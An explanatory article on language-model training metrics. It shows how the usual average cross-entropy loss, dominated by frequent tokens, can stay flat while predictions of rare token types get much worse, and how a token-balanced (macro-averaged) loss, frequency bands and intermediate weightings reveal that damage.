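# How average training loss hides damage to rare tokens in language models, and how a token-balanced loss reveals it

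## What does a language model's training loss average over?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and track its progress with the training loss, which falls as the predictions improve. The training loss is an average over every place in the text where the model makes a prediction. A common word fills many of those places and a rare word very few, so predictions of rare words can get much worse while the training loss stays flat. The token-balanced loss reveals this damage by giving each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary the same weight.

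### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a text reaches the model, a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of characters in computer code. The vocabulary is the list of all tokens the tokeniser can produce, and it usually has tens of thousands of entries, sometimes well over 100,000. Most developers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the list as a new token, until the list reaches the planned length. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words usually stay in several pieces.

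The word "token" can mean either a type or an occurrence, and the difference matters for any average. A token type is one entry in the vocabulary. An occurrence is one place in a text where a given type is the correct next token. If each word is one token, "the dog chased the cat" has five occurrences but only four types, since "the" appears twice.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the prediction task with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every type in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Only the probability of "chocolate" enters the loss. The model also has to predict "like" from "I really", and so on, so a thousand-token text provides about a thousand predictions, and nobody has to label the right answers by hand.

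The probabilities come out of the model's last layer. By that point the model has turned the context into a list of numbers, h. The last layer holds one row of numbers for each token type v, its output vector w_v, and the score of that type is the product w_v · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). A function with the name softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

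p(v | context) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so a higher score for one type lowers the probability of all the others.

### The loss of a single prediction

The loss on one prediction is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model assigned to the correct token. This is the prediction's cross-entropy, measured in nats. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 4.61 nats when p is 0.01, and it has no upper limit. Each increase of one nat means that p fell to about 37% of its previous value.

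The logarithm is useful because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The model with the lowest total loss on a text therefore gives the text the highest probability and could compress it best. With logarithms to base 2, a token's loss is the number of bits that an ideal compression scheme would use to encode it, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

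Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 in two predictions, its average loss is 2.65 nats and its perplexity is about 14, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over 14 tokens both times. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Some developers plot "log-perplexity", which Raschka explains is the same as the average cross-entropy.

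### The average as a weighted sum

The toy text "no no yes no maybe no no yes no no" has ten tokens of three types. If a model's mean loss is 0.4 nats where the right token is "no", 1.6 where it is "yes" and 4.0 where it is "maybe", the seven "no" tokens contribute 2.8 nats, the two "yes" tokens 3.2 and the one "maybe" token 4.0. The total is 10 nats, so the average is 1 nat per token. Grouping the losses by type in this way gives the same average as adding them in text order.

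| Token type | Occurrences | Share of occurrences | Mean loss (nats) | Share × mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| yes | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| maybe | 1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| All | 10 | 1.0 | | 1.00 |

In general, if type v has n_v occurrences among N in total, and ℓ_v is the mean loss at those occurrences, then

average loss = Σ_v (n_v / N) × ℓ_v

This only regroups the same terms, so it holds exactly for every model and every text, provided that the shares and the losses come from the same text. Each type's weight is its share of the tokens. Raising the loss on every "no" by one nat would raise the average by 0.7 nats, and doing the same for every "maybe" would raise it by 0.1 nats.

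The mean loss of a token type covers only the positions where that type is the correct next token. If a model handles "maybe" badly as part of the context, the resulting increase in loss counts toward the mean losses of the tokens that follow.

The average also depends on how the tokeniser splits words, because a word split into three tokens counts as three occurrences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this as one reason perplexities are hard to compare between model families. To avoid this problem, some researchers divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which gives a figure in bits per byte. This changes only the divisor, so every occurrence still enters the sum once and frequent types still supply most of the terms.

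### Zipf's law

In real text the weights differ by several orders of magnitude. Word counts in most languages roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. The second most common word therefore appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. In the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of" for about 3.5%. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) points out that tokens show the same pattern.

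On an exact Zipf curve with 50,000 types, the most frequent type would make up 8.8% of all occurrences and the 10,000th about one in 114,000. The first 2,500 types, a twentieth of the vocabulary, would make up 74%. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, a study of how vocabulary size affects the loss, found similar shares in two large collections of web text often used for training. The 2,500 most frequent words make up 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, and 75.5% of OpenWebText, a broader and less carefully filtered collection. The close match is partly luck, because the share depends on the number of types; with 300,000 types, the same formula gives 64%. Kim counted words, not tokens, but this hardly matters for the most frequent words, because a vocabulary of 24,000 already holds nearly all of the 2,500 as single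 tokens.

Researchers call the few very common types the head of the distribution and the many rare ones the tail. About a quarter of the running text in both collections is in the tail, outside the 2,500 words, but it is spread over so many types that each one has almost no weight.

### Training loss and held-out loss

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program computes the average loss and its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to update the parameters. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that parameters with small gradients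 still change at a useful pace.

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, whatever the current batch contains. It keeps them from growing very large, and developers use it because it often yields a better model. Kim's experiments use common settings, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate (a factor that scales each update) that peaks at 0.0006. Each step shrinks the parameters by the product of these two numbers, which is at most 0.006%.

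Training loss is the average loss over the batches the optimiser uses to update the model. Held-out loss is the same average over text kept out of training. Developers check it because a model that sees the same text many times can lower its training loss by memorising that text, without getting better at anything else. If the model sees each text only once, every batch is new to it when the loss is computed, so the two losses normally stay close together. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), or *Drop Dropout* for short, studies this single-pass training and takes its held-out text from the same mixture as its training text.

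Kim trained on about 40 billion characters and measured the loss on 5 billion held-out characters. A held-out set can also be narrow. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on one fixed sample of the company's own code.

Held-out loss is also an average over token occurrences, so common tokens dominate it just as they dominate the training loss. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observe in *Paloma* that evaluations commonly report perplexity on one undivided body of held-out text, even though that text mixes many varieties of language.

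### Why developers watch one curve

Developers usually plot the average loss, though they could plot a separate loss for every token type. The average takes almost no extra computation, since the training program already computes the loss at every step, and measuring it on held-out text requires only a pass over that text. The curve is also fairly smooth, because each point averages a very large number of predictions and because the loss falls when the right token becomes slightly more probable, even if the model's top choice is still wrong.

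Test scores are a coarser measure than loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized models score near chance on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, but that their loss on the correct answers to the same problems is still informative. In the same study, benchmark results plotted against held-out loss fell on a single curve for all the runs, which covered several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text.

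Developers trust the average mainly because of this link with general ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the model learns next-token prediction. Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure for comparing their models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that developers have also relied on the rule that lower loss means a better model for decisions such as which model to choose, when to stop training and how to allocate resources.

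A model with a lower pretraining loss does not always perform better on tasks. Pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, as Kaplan notes. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that had the same design, size and amount of training text and differed only in weight decay, and tested them on reasoning tasks after further training. Models with lower loss tended to do better, but in three of the five groups of models, some with a lower loss did worse. The weight decay that gave the lowest held-out loss also did not always produce the best final model.

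## How can the average stay flat while rare tokens get much worse?

Suppose a developer measures two language models on the same held-out text. They may be separate models or two checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. Because the text is the same, every token type keeps its share of the occurrences, and only the losses differ. The developer now sorts the vocabulary into groups, with each type in exactly one group. If s_g is group g's share of the occurrences and δ_g is the change in the mean loss over those occurrences, then subtracting one average from the other gives

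change in average loss = Σ_g s_g × δ_g

In the ten-token text above, if the loss on "maybe" rises by 1 nat, this adds 0.1 nats to the average. If the loss on "no", which makes up 70% of the tokens, falls by 0.15 nats at the same time, this subtracts 0.105 nats, so the average falls by 0.005 nats overall.

### Dilution and offsetting

Damage to a group of tokens can disappear from the average through dilution or offsetting. Dilution happens because the average weights each group's loss by its share of the tokens, so a large rise in a very small group's loss barely changes the average. This can happen even if the loss on every other group stays the same. Offsetting happens when other groups improve enough to cancel the damage, and it can hide harm to a group that is too large for dilution.

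Damage to a small group is also the easiest to offset. If the average loss rises by δ on a group that makes up a share s of token occurrences, the loss on the remaining occurrences needs to fall by only s/(1 − s) × δ on average to keep the overall average unchanged. For a group with 1% of occurrences, an average improvement of about 0.01 nats on the rest offsets each nat of harm.

During training, most predictions are still improving, so damage to rare tokens makes the average loss fall a little more slowly than it otherwise would. A developer cannot see this slowdown on the loss plot, because the plot has no curve from a run without the damage for comparison.

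### A vocabulary of 50,000 types

If token frequencies follow an exact Zipf curve with 50,000 types, the type at rank k occurs in proportion to 1/k. A group's share of occurrences is then the sum of 1/k over its ranks, divided by the sum over all ranks. The sum over all 50,000 ranks is about 11.40, and the sum over the rarest half, ranks 25,001 to 50,000, is very nearly ln 2, or 0.693. The rarest half of the vocabulary therefore accounts for 0.693/11.40, or about 6.1%, of occurrences.

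If the loss on those 25,000 types rises by 1 nat, the average rises by 0.061 nats. If the loss on the other 25,000 types falls by 0.07 nats over the same period, it lowers the average by 0.939 × 0.07, or 0.066 nats. Overall, the average falls by about 0.005 nats, even though the model has become much worse at predicting half of the vocabulary.

The same calculation for other groups shows how quickly the effect on the average shrinks towards the end of the tail:

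| Group whose loss rises by 1 nat | Types | Share of occurrences | Rise in the average (nats) | Gain elsewhere that cancels it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the 2,500 most frequent | 47,500 | 26.3% | 0.263 | 0.357 |
| Rarest half | 25,000 | 6.1% | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| Rarest tenth | 5,000 | 0.92% | 0.0092 | 0.0093 |
| Rarest hundredth | 500 | 0.088% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

Offsetting also occurs in real models. Kim compared vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 entries on the same text and added up the losses on the pieces of each word, so words can serve as the groups. In the runs on about 30 billion tokens, the average loss fell from 2.991 nats with the smallest vocabulary to 2.941 with the largest. The 2,500 most frequent words accounted for 77.6% of the total loss with the smallest vocabulary and 74.2% with the largest. Multiplying these percentages by the averages shows that the frequent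 words' contribution fell by 0.14 nats, from 2.32 to 2.18, while the contribution of all other words rose by 0.09, from 0.67 to 0.76.

### How much damage can a given change conceal?

If no group improves, the average does limit the damage. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, so no single term can exceed the total, and

δ_g ≤ (change in average loss) / s_g

If the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the loss on the rarest half of the 50,000 types can rise by at most 0.16 nats, and the loss on the rarest tenth by at most 1.1. For the rarest 500 types the limit is 11.3 nats, which is more than the loss of a model that gives every type equal probability. The bound is therefore useful for large groups of types but too loose to be much use for a few hundred rare ones.

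If the loss on other groups of tokens can fall, the change in the average no longer limits how much the loss on rare tokens can rise. The average stays level if the loss on the rarest half of the vocabulary rises by 5 nats while the loss on the other half falls by 0.32 nats. A larger fall in the other half would offset a larger rise in the rarest half.

A flat average still limits how much rare tokens can worsen, because the losses on other tokens cannot fall below zero to offset the damage. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study the highest mean loss that a model can have on any subgroup with at least a given share of the data. For losses that are never negative, their formula implies that this worst case is at most the average divided by the share. With an average of 3 nats, the rarest half of the vocabulary could have a mean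 loss of up to 49 nats. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the limit is too loose to rule out any damage that a developer would worry about.

A lower average on the same text guarantees only that at least one group improved, and that group could be a single very common token type. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) uses the same weighted sum to prove a related result about the model with the lowest average among those under consideration. Any model with different group losses must be worse for at least one group, because a model that was better for some groups and worse for none would have a lower average still. Switching from the lowest-average model to one with a lower loss on rare tokens therefore always raises some other group's loss.

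### Run-to-run noise

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses. The seed is a number that the developer sets before training, and it determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. When two choices of settings produce losses that differ by less than the spread between seeds, the difference is not evidence that either choice is better.

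*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured the spread by training a model with 50 million parameters five times on 6 billion tokens. The held-out loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across the five runs. Little of this came from the limited size of the held-out set, which would give only 0.0006 on its own. The part due to the seed was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens.

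The difference between two single runs varies about 1.4 times as much as either run does. As a rough rule, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the difference reaches twice its own spread, which is about 0.008 nats in the OpenEuroLLM setting and 0.023 in the other. On the Zipf curve, with no gains elsewhere, loss on the rarest tenth of the vocabulary could rise by about 0.8 and 2.5 nats respectively before the change in average loss crossed these thresholds. Loss on the rarest half could rise by only 0.12 and 0.38 nats, so a full nat of damage there would be clearly visible in the average unless gains elsewhere offset it. In the example with offsetting gains, average loss falls by 0.005 nats, which is below both thresholds.

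Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* that there is no universal threshold for a meaningful change in loss, but that optimiser studies routinely treat differences of about 0.01 nats as meaningful. In their own tests on a model with 124 million parameters, changing the starting values moved the loss curve by 0.011 nats on average, and changing the data order moved it by 0.016. They measured the gap along the whole curve, so these figures are not directly comparable with the standard deviations above, but they are of the same order as the improvements optimiser studies report.

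An increase in average loss can also look flat on a plot and still be real. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) trained models on film reviews with five seeds for each setting. The average training loss rose from 0.051 nats with no weight decay to 0.068 nats with the strongest weight decay in the main comparison. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.001 nats, so the rise was not chance. Repeating the runs does not identify which tokens caused the rise, however, and a developer who can train a very large model only once cannot measure the variation between seeds.

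### Damage across a wide tail

Whether the average hides the damage depends on the harmed types' combined share of tokens, not on how rare each type is. Damage to a single very rare type will never show. But if the loss rises by 1 nat on all 47,500 types outside the top 2,500, the average rises by 0.263 nats and perplexity by 30%. To hide that, the loss on the 2,500 common types would have to fall by 0.36 nats, which is a large improvement when their predictions improve only slowly late in training.

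Kunstner and colleagues make this point by contrasting language with a two-class problem split 99 to 1, where a model can do badly on the rare class and barely raise the average loss. With a long tail, the rare classes together can make up much or even most of the data. To test such a case, they combined the ten classes of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 10,000 further classes. The original classes have about 5,000 images each and the added ones have five, so each added class is a thousand times rarer, but together the added classes make up half of the images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, and the overall loss stalled as well. Its slow progress on rare words shows up in a language model's average loss in the same way.

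A flat average therefore rules out some kinds of damage. Only an equally large gain on common tokens could cancel large, uniform harm across the whole tail, but a tiny gain can cancel harm confined to the last few thousand types. The developer also has to know which types were harmed, because in the table above the same 1-nat rise adds between 0.0009 and 0.263 nats to the average, depending on the group.

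### Simpson's paradox

The mismatch between an average and its parts resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup vanishes or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example in which 61% of treated men recover, compared with 57% of untreated men, and 44% of treated women recover, compared with 40% of untreated women. Yet the overall recovery rate is 50% with or without treatment. Each overall rate is an average weighted by the numbers of men and women, and women, who recover less often in this example, make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

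On a fixed held-out text, each token group has the same weight in the average at every evaluation, so if every group's loss rises, the average must rise too. The average can stay flat while rare tokens get worse only if at least one other group improves.

The comparison does hold when the text changes between measurements, as it can when a developer alters the mixture of training text partway through a run. Suppose that half of the tokens come from easy text with a loss of 2.0 nats and half from hard text with a loss of 4.0, for an average of 3.0. Later the model does worse on both, at 2.1 and 4.1, but easy text now makes up 60% of the mixture. The average has fallen to 2.9. The formula for a change in loss then needs an extra term for the shift in shares:

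change in average loss = Σ_g s_g(new) × δ_g + Σ_g [s_g(new) − s_g(old)] × ℓ_g(old)

In this example, changes in loss contribute +0.1 nats and the shift in token shares contributes −0.2 nats. Measuring both checkpoints on the same text removes the contribution from the shift in shares.

Even on one fixed text, two ways of averaging can rank models differently. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes how one model can score better than another when a metric is computed on each sample and then averaged, but worse when the same metric is computed once on the whole data set. The paper attributes both this reversal and Simpson's paradox to the difference between the two ways of computing a metric.

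### Micro- and macro-averaging

Classification, the task of assigning each item to one of several classes, has standard names for two such averages. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions, so each class counts in proportion to its size. Macro-averaging computes a score for each class and then weights the classes equally. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier labels 80 of 100 items correctly across three classes, so its micro-averaged recall, the share of items it labels correctly, is 80.0%. Its recall on one class is only 50%, and its macro-averaged recall is 74.4%.

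The average loss is a micro-average over occurrences, so each token type counts in proportion to how often it appears. The token-balanced loss is a macro-average, which gives every token type equal weight. In the example where the average loss fell by 0.005 nats, the balanced loss would rise by 0.465 nats.

A token type's mean loss is more comparable to a class's recall than to its F1, a common score that combines recall with precision. Mean loss and recall both cover only the cases where that type or class is the right answer. Precision, by contrast, falls when the model predicts a class where it does not belong. If a language model gives too much probability to a rare token in the wrong places, it raises the losses of the tokens that should have appeared there.

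Either the micro-average or the macro-average can be higher. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a micro-averaged F1 of 0.892 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.843 on Covertype, a data set of forest types. The macro-average was lower because the classifier did worse on the less common types. On Dry Bean, another data set with several classes, the macro-average was slightly higher.

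The comparison with recall fails for very large errors, because a token's loss has no upper limit. Recall cannot drop below zero, so a class with 1% of the items can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a group with 1% of the token occurrences adds 0.05 nats to the average loss if its own loss rises by 5 nats, and 0.1 if it rises by 10, so extreme damage to a small group can become visible in the average.

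## How is a token-balanced loss computed?

The token-balanced loss takes the mean loss of each token type and averages these means with equal weight. Pinto and colleagues define it for a batch of B text sequences with C predictions each:

token-balanced loss = (1/V) Σ_v [ (1/n_v) Σ_{(b,c): y_{b,c,v} = 1} ℓ_{b,c} ]

V is the number of types in the vocabulary, and ℓ_{b,c} is the loss on the prediction at position c of sequence b. The indicator y_{b,c,v} is 1 if type v is the correct token there and 0 otherwise, so the inner sum includes only the occurrences of type v. The number of those occurrences is n_v. The expression in square brackets is therefore the type's mean loss, ℓ_v, and the whole formula is (1/V) Σ_v ℓ_v.

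For the ten-token text above, the token-balanced loss is (0.4 + 1.6 + 4.0)/3, or 2 nats, while the average loss is 1 nat.

The paper itself calls this loss "token-balanced training loss" in the text, "class-balanced loss" in a figure and "per-token loss" in a table. "Per-token loss" is easy to misread because many authors use it for the loss on a single prediction.

### The algorithm

The computation needs two lists with one entry per token type: a running sum of losses and a count, both starting at zero.

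1. For each prediction, compute the loss, add it to the sum of the correct token's type, and add 1 to that type's count.
2. After the last prediction, divide each type's sum by its count.
3. Average the results over the types.

For 50,000 types, this means storing 100,000 numbers, which is negligible next to the model itself. The program must also keep the individual losses, which training code often averages immediately. Pinto and colleagues' pseudocode also records whether the model's top prediction was correct, which gives an accuracy for each type with essentially no extra computation.

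The same result comes from a single weighted sum over all occurrences. Each loss at an occurrence of type v enters ℓ_v with weight 1/n_v, and ℓ_v enters the final average with weight 1/K, where K is the number of types in that average. So

token-balanced loss = Σ_i ℓ_i / (K × n_v(i))

where i runs over the occurrences and v(i) is the type that occurs at i. In the ten-token text, each "no" has a weight of 1/21, each "yes" 1/6 and the single "maybe" 1/3, whereas the average loss gives every occurrence 1/10.

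Work on image classification calls this inverse-frequency weighting, but the scale can differ. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) gives each sample the weight 1/n and divides the total by the number of samples instead of the number of classes. On the ten-token text, this gives 0.6 instead of 2. Models rank in the same order on a given text either way, but the value is no longer the mean loss of a typical type.

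The losses should also be averaged in nats, before any conversion to perplexity. Magnusson and colleagues averaged perplexities over different kinds of text with equal weight, and one of their models reached a perplexity of 391,171 (a loss of 12.9 nats) on scientific papers, one of seven kinds of text in that collection. If the other six had a loss of 3 nats each, the mean loss would be 4.4 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 82, but the mean of the seven perplexities would be about 56,000. A few badly predicted token types would dominate a balanced average of perplexities in the same way.

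### The 50,000-type example

In the 50,000-type vocabulary described earlier, a 1-nat rise in the loss on the rarest half adds 0.5 nats to the token-balanced loss. The 0.07-nat improvement on the other half subtracts 0.035 nats, which leaves a net rise of 0.465 nats. The loss on the other half would have to fall by 1 nat to offset the damage.

| Group whose loss rises by 1 nat | Rise in the average (nats) | Rise in the balanced loss (nats) |
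|---|---|---|
| 2,500 most frequent types | 0.737 | 0.05 |
| All other types | 0.263 | 0.95 |
| Rarest half | 0.061 | 0.5 |
| Rarest tenth | 0.0092 | 0.1 |
| Rarest hundredth | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

The type at rank k has a weight of 1/(11.40 × k) in the average loss and 1/50,000 in the balanced loss. These weights are equal at a rank of about 4,400, so the 4,400 most common types lose weight and all the others gain. The rarest type gains the most, at 11.4-fold, while the most common type's weight shrinks by a factor of about 4,400. The balanced loss is still an average, so damage to a few hundred types moves it by only about a hundredth of a nat. It is also poor at detecting a failure on common words, which the average loss would show immediately.

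Weighting all types equally makes content words count for more in the score and grammatical words for less. Gowda, Lignos and colleagues (2021) made this argument for machine translation in *Macro-Average*, since the usual scores reward a system far more for getting "if" and "and" right than "xylophone". They computed an F1 score for each type and averaged the scores. Across nine systems that turned database entries into English, this macro-average had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of meaning, against 0.61 for the micro-average. The gap is weak evidence because it reflects the order of only two of the 36 pairs of systems. Neither score correlated significantly with fluency ratings.

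### Types that do not occur

If a type never occurs in the text, n_v is zero and the formula is undefined. Suppose the vocabulary had a fourth type, "perhaps", that does not occur in the ten-token text. Counting its loss as zero and dividing by the whole vocabulary gives 6.0/4, or 1.5 nats. This treats "perhaps" as perfectly predicted, although the model never had to predict it. The measured loss would also tend to rise on a longer text simply because more types occur.

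Dividing by the number of types that do occur gives 2 nats. Gowda and colleagues do nearly the same, dividing by the number of types that appear in the reference translation, the system's output, or both. This average leaves out the types missing from the text, which are mostly the rarest. A developer comparing two checkpoints should use the same text and the same list of types for both.

Another solution takes the frequencies from a much larger reference text. If type v has a share q_v of that text, each of its occurrences among the N predictions gets a weight of 1/(V × N × q_v). A type missing from the sample then adds nothing, but in other samples it adds more than an equal share, so the errors cancel on average if both texts come from the same source. This makes the loss noisier, because a type's total weight now depends on how often it happens to appear in the sample. *Power-Law Decay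 Loss for Text Generation Finetuning* (Shao, 2025) proposes a frequency-weighted training loss that also takes its frequencies from a reference text. It adds a tiny constant to each frequency to avoid dividing by zero when a type is absent from that text.

### Why one batch is too short

For their smaller models, Pinto and colleagues used batches of 64 sequences with 128 tokens each. The first token of a sequence has no context to predict it from, so a batch contains 64 × 127, or 8,128, predictions. Their vocabulary has 32,005 types, so each batch must leave out at least 74% of them. The actual share is much higher because common types fill most of the positions.

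The table below shows expected results for random samples from the 50,000-type Zipf curve. The last two columns give the standard error, the typical distance between the measured loss and its true value, assuming that losses at single occurrences have a standard deviation of 3 nats for every type. The balanced loss covers only the types that occur in the sample.

| Predictions | Types that occur | Types that occur once | Standard error of the average (nats) | Standard error of the balanced loss (nats) |
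|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,128 | 3,300 | 2,600 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| 100,000 | 19,700 | 11,700 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,400 | 6,100 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Computing a balanced loss for each batch and averaging the results would still give common types more weight, because each type would count in proportion to the share of batches in which it appears. The most common type appears in every batch of 8,128 predictions and the rarest in 1.4% of them, so the most common type would count about 70 times as much as the rarest.

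The solution is to add up each type's losses and occurrences across batches and divide only once, at the end. During training, these sums mix losses from successive versions of the model, and a rare type's few occurrences may all fall early or late in the batches being summed. Running a single checkpoint over a fixed held-out text avoids this. Magnusson and colleagues do this and record each type's count as well as its mean, so a reader can pool results from several texts and see how much data each mean is based on.

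### Sampling noise

A type that occurs once counts as much as the most common type, although its mean rests on a single prediction. If the losses at the occurrences of type v are independent and have variance σ_v², their mean has variance σ_v²/n_v. For a given set of counts, this leads to

variance of the balanced loss = (1/K²) Σ_v σ_v² / n_v

variance of the average loss = (1/N²) Σ_v n_v × σ_v²

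If the loss has the same variance σ² for every type, the average loss over N predictions has variance σ²/N. In the balanced loss, a type that occurs once contributes 10,000 times as much variance as a type that occurs 10,000 times. In the sample of a million predictions, the 6,100 types that occur once make up 0.6% of the text but account for 38% of the balanced loss's variance. On this sample, the balanced loss is only as precise as an average loss measured on about 140,000 predictions.

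That precision is still good enough to detect a change of 0.465 nats. But the mean loss of a rare type that occurs only once has a standard error of 3 nats, so a developer needs far less data to trust a balanced loss over thousands of types than to trust a list of the types that got worse.

Estimates from real text are noisier than this calculation suggests, because occurrences are not independent. A rare surname may appear 20 times in one article and nowhere else, and the developer learns little more from those 20 appearances than from one. Magnusson and colleagues warn that some of their kinds of text, especially books, contain only dozens of documents. But comparing two checkpoints on the same text removes much of the noise, because both tend to have high loss on the same occurrences.

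A token-balanced loss also needs more text than an average loss. Magnusson and colleagues checked how much perplexity varied over 20 random samples and chose at least 100,000 tokens for each narrow kind of text and a million for each broader source. These sizes work for an average loss. On the Zipf curve, however, a sample of 100,000 tokens would miss 61% of the vocabulary, and 59% of the token types it did include would occur only once.

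### Loss by frequency band

A single balanced loss does not show which types had their loss rise. To find out, a developer can sort the types into frequency bands and plot the mean loss of each band. The frequencies should come from the training text, so that chance in the held-out sample does not move a type into a different band.

Researchers have drawn the bands in several ways. Pinto and colleagues use powers of three. Their lowest band contains types that occur one to three times in their film reviews, and their highest, for types that occur 19,683 to 59,049 times, contains only "the" and two punctuation marks. Kunstner and colleagues put about 10% of the training tokens in each band, so the overall loss is the plain average of the ten band losses.

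On a Zipf curve, the two schemes give nearly the same bands except among the few most common types, because types whose counts span a factor of three make up about ln 3/11.40, or 9.6%, of occurrences wherever the band lies. In both schemes, the lowest band contains about two-thirds of the vocabulary, so a 1-nat rise in loss on the rarest 500 types raises that band's loss by only about 0.01 nats. Splitting the lowest band further would make such damage visible, but each part needs enough text to keep the noise down.

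Magnusson and colleagues group types by their ID number in the vocabulary instead of counting how often each one occurs. Their three groups are IDs up to 1,000, from 1,001 to 10,000, and above 10,000. Byte-pair encoding adds common pieces first, so low IDs tend to belong to frequent types. The match is loose, with an average correlation of −0.52 between a type's ID and its frequency in their evaluation texts. Kim compares only the 2,500 most frequent words and the 20,000 rarest.

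### Cut-offs and intermediate weights

Setting a minimum count removes the noisiest types. Magnusson and colleagues require at least five occurrences when they look for types that a larger model predicts worse than a smaller one. With this cut-off, each type contributes at most a fifth of the variance that a single occurrence would. But in the million-prediction sample it leaves only about 21,400 of the 47,400 types that occur, and it discards the types where a developer would expect the worst damage. A longer text is a better solution, since at ten million predictions almost every type occurs at least five times.

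Other weights lie between the average and the balanced loss. Shao's formula gives each occurrence a weight of 1/f^α, leaving out the tiny constant, where f is the type's frequency. A type's total weight is then proportional to its count raised to the power 1 − α. Setting α to 0 gives the average loss and setting it to 1 gives the balanced loss, provided that the developer divides by the sum of the weights. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* describes the case α = 0.5, inverse-square-root weighting, as a way to avoid very large weights on rare classes. In the 50,000-type example, the three settings compare as follows:

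| α | Weight of the 2,500 most frequent types | Weight of the next 22,500 | Weight of the rarest half | Change in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average loss) | 74% | 20% | 6% | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 49% | 29% | +0.244 |
| 1 (balanced loss) | 5% | 45% | 50% | +0.465 |

The square-root version still shows the damage clearly, and its standard error at a million predictions is about 0.005 nats instead of 0.008. But it is harder to interpret, because it is neither the loss on a typical token of text nor the loss on a typical type.

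In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) use the name "class-balanced loss" for another scheme. They argue that each new image of a class adds less information than the one before, because it may nearly duplicate an earlier one. They weight each sample by (1 − β)/(1 − β^n), where n is the number of samples in its class and β is a setting between 0 and 1. A β of 0 leaves the loss unweighted, and as β approaches 1 the weight approaches 1/n. Applied to tokens with β = 0.999, the scheme would give a type with 100,000 occurrences about 100 times the total weight of a type with ten, compared with 10,000 times in the average loss and equal weight in the token-balanced loss.

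Gowda and colleagues define a score that weights each type by its count plus a constant k, and they note that a very large k turns it into the macro-average. Applying these weights to the loss on a text of N tokens in which all V types occur gives a mixture of the average loss, with weight N/(N + kV), and the balanced loss, with weight kV/(N + kV). The mixture therefore adds no information to those two figures.

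### Changing the tokeniser

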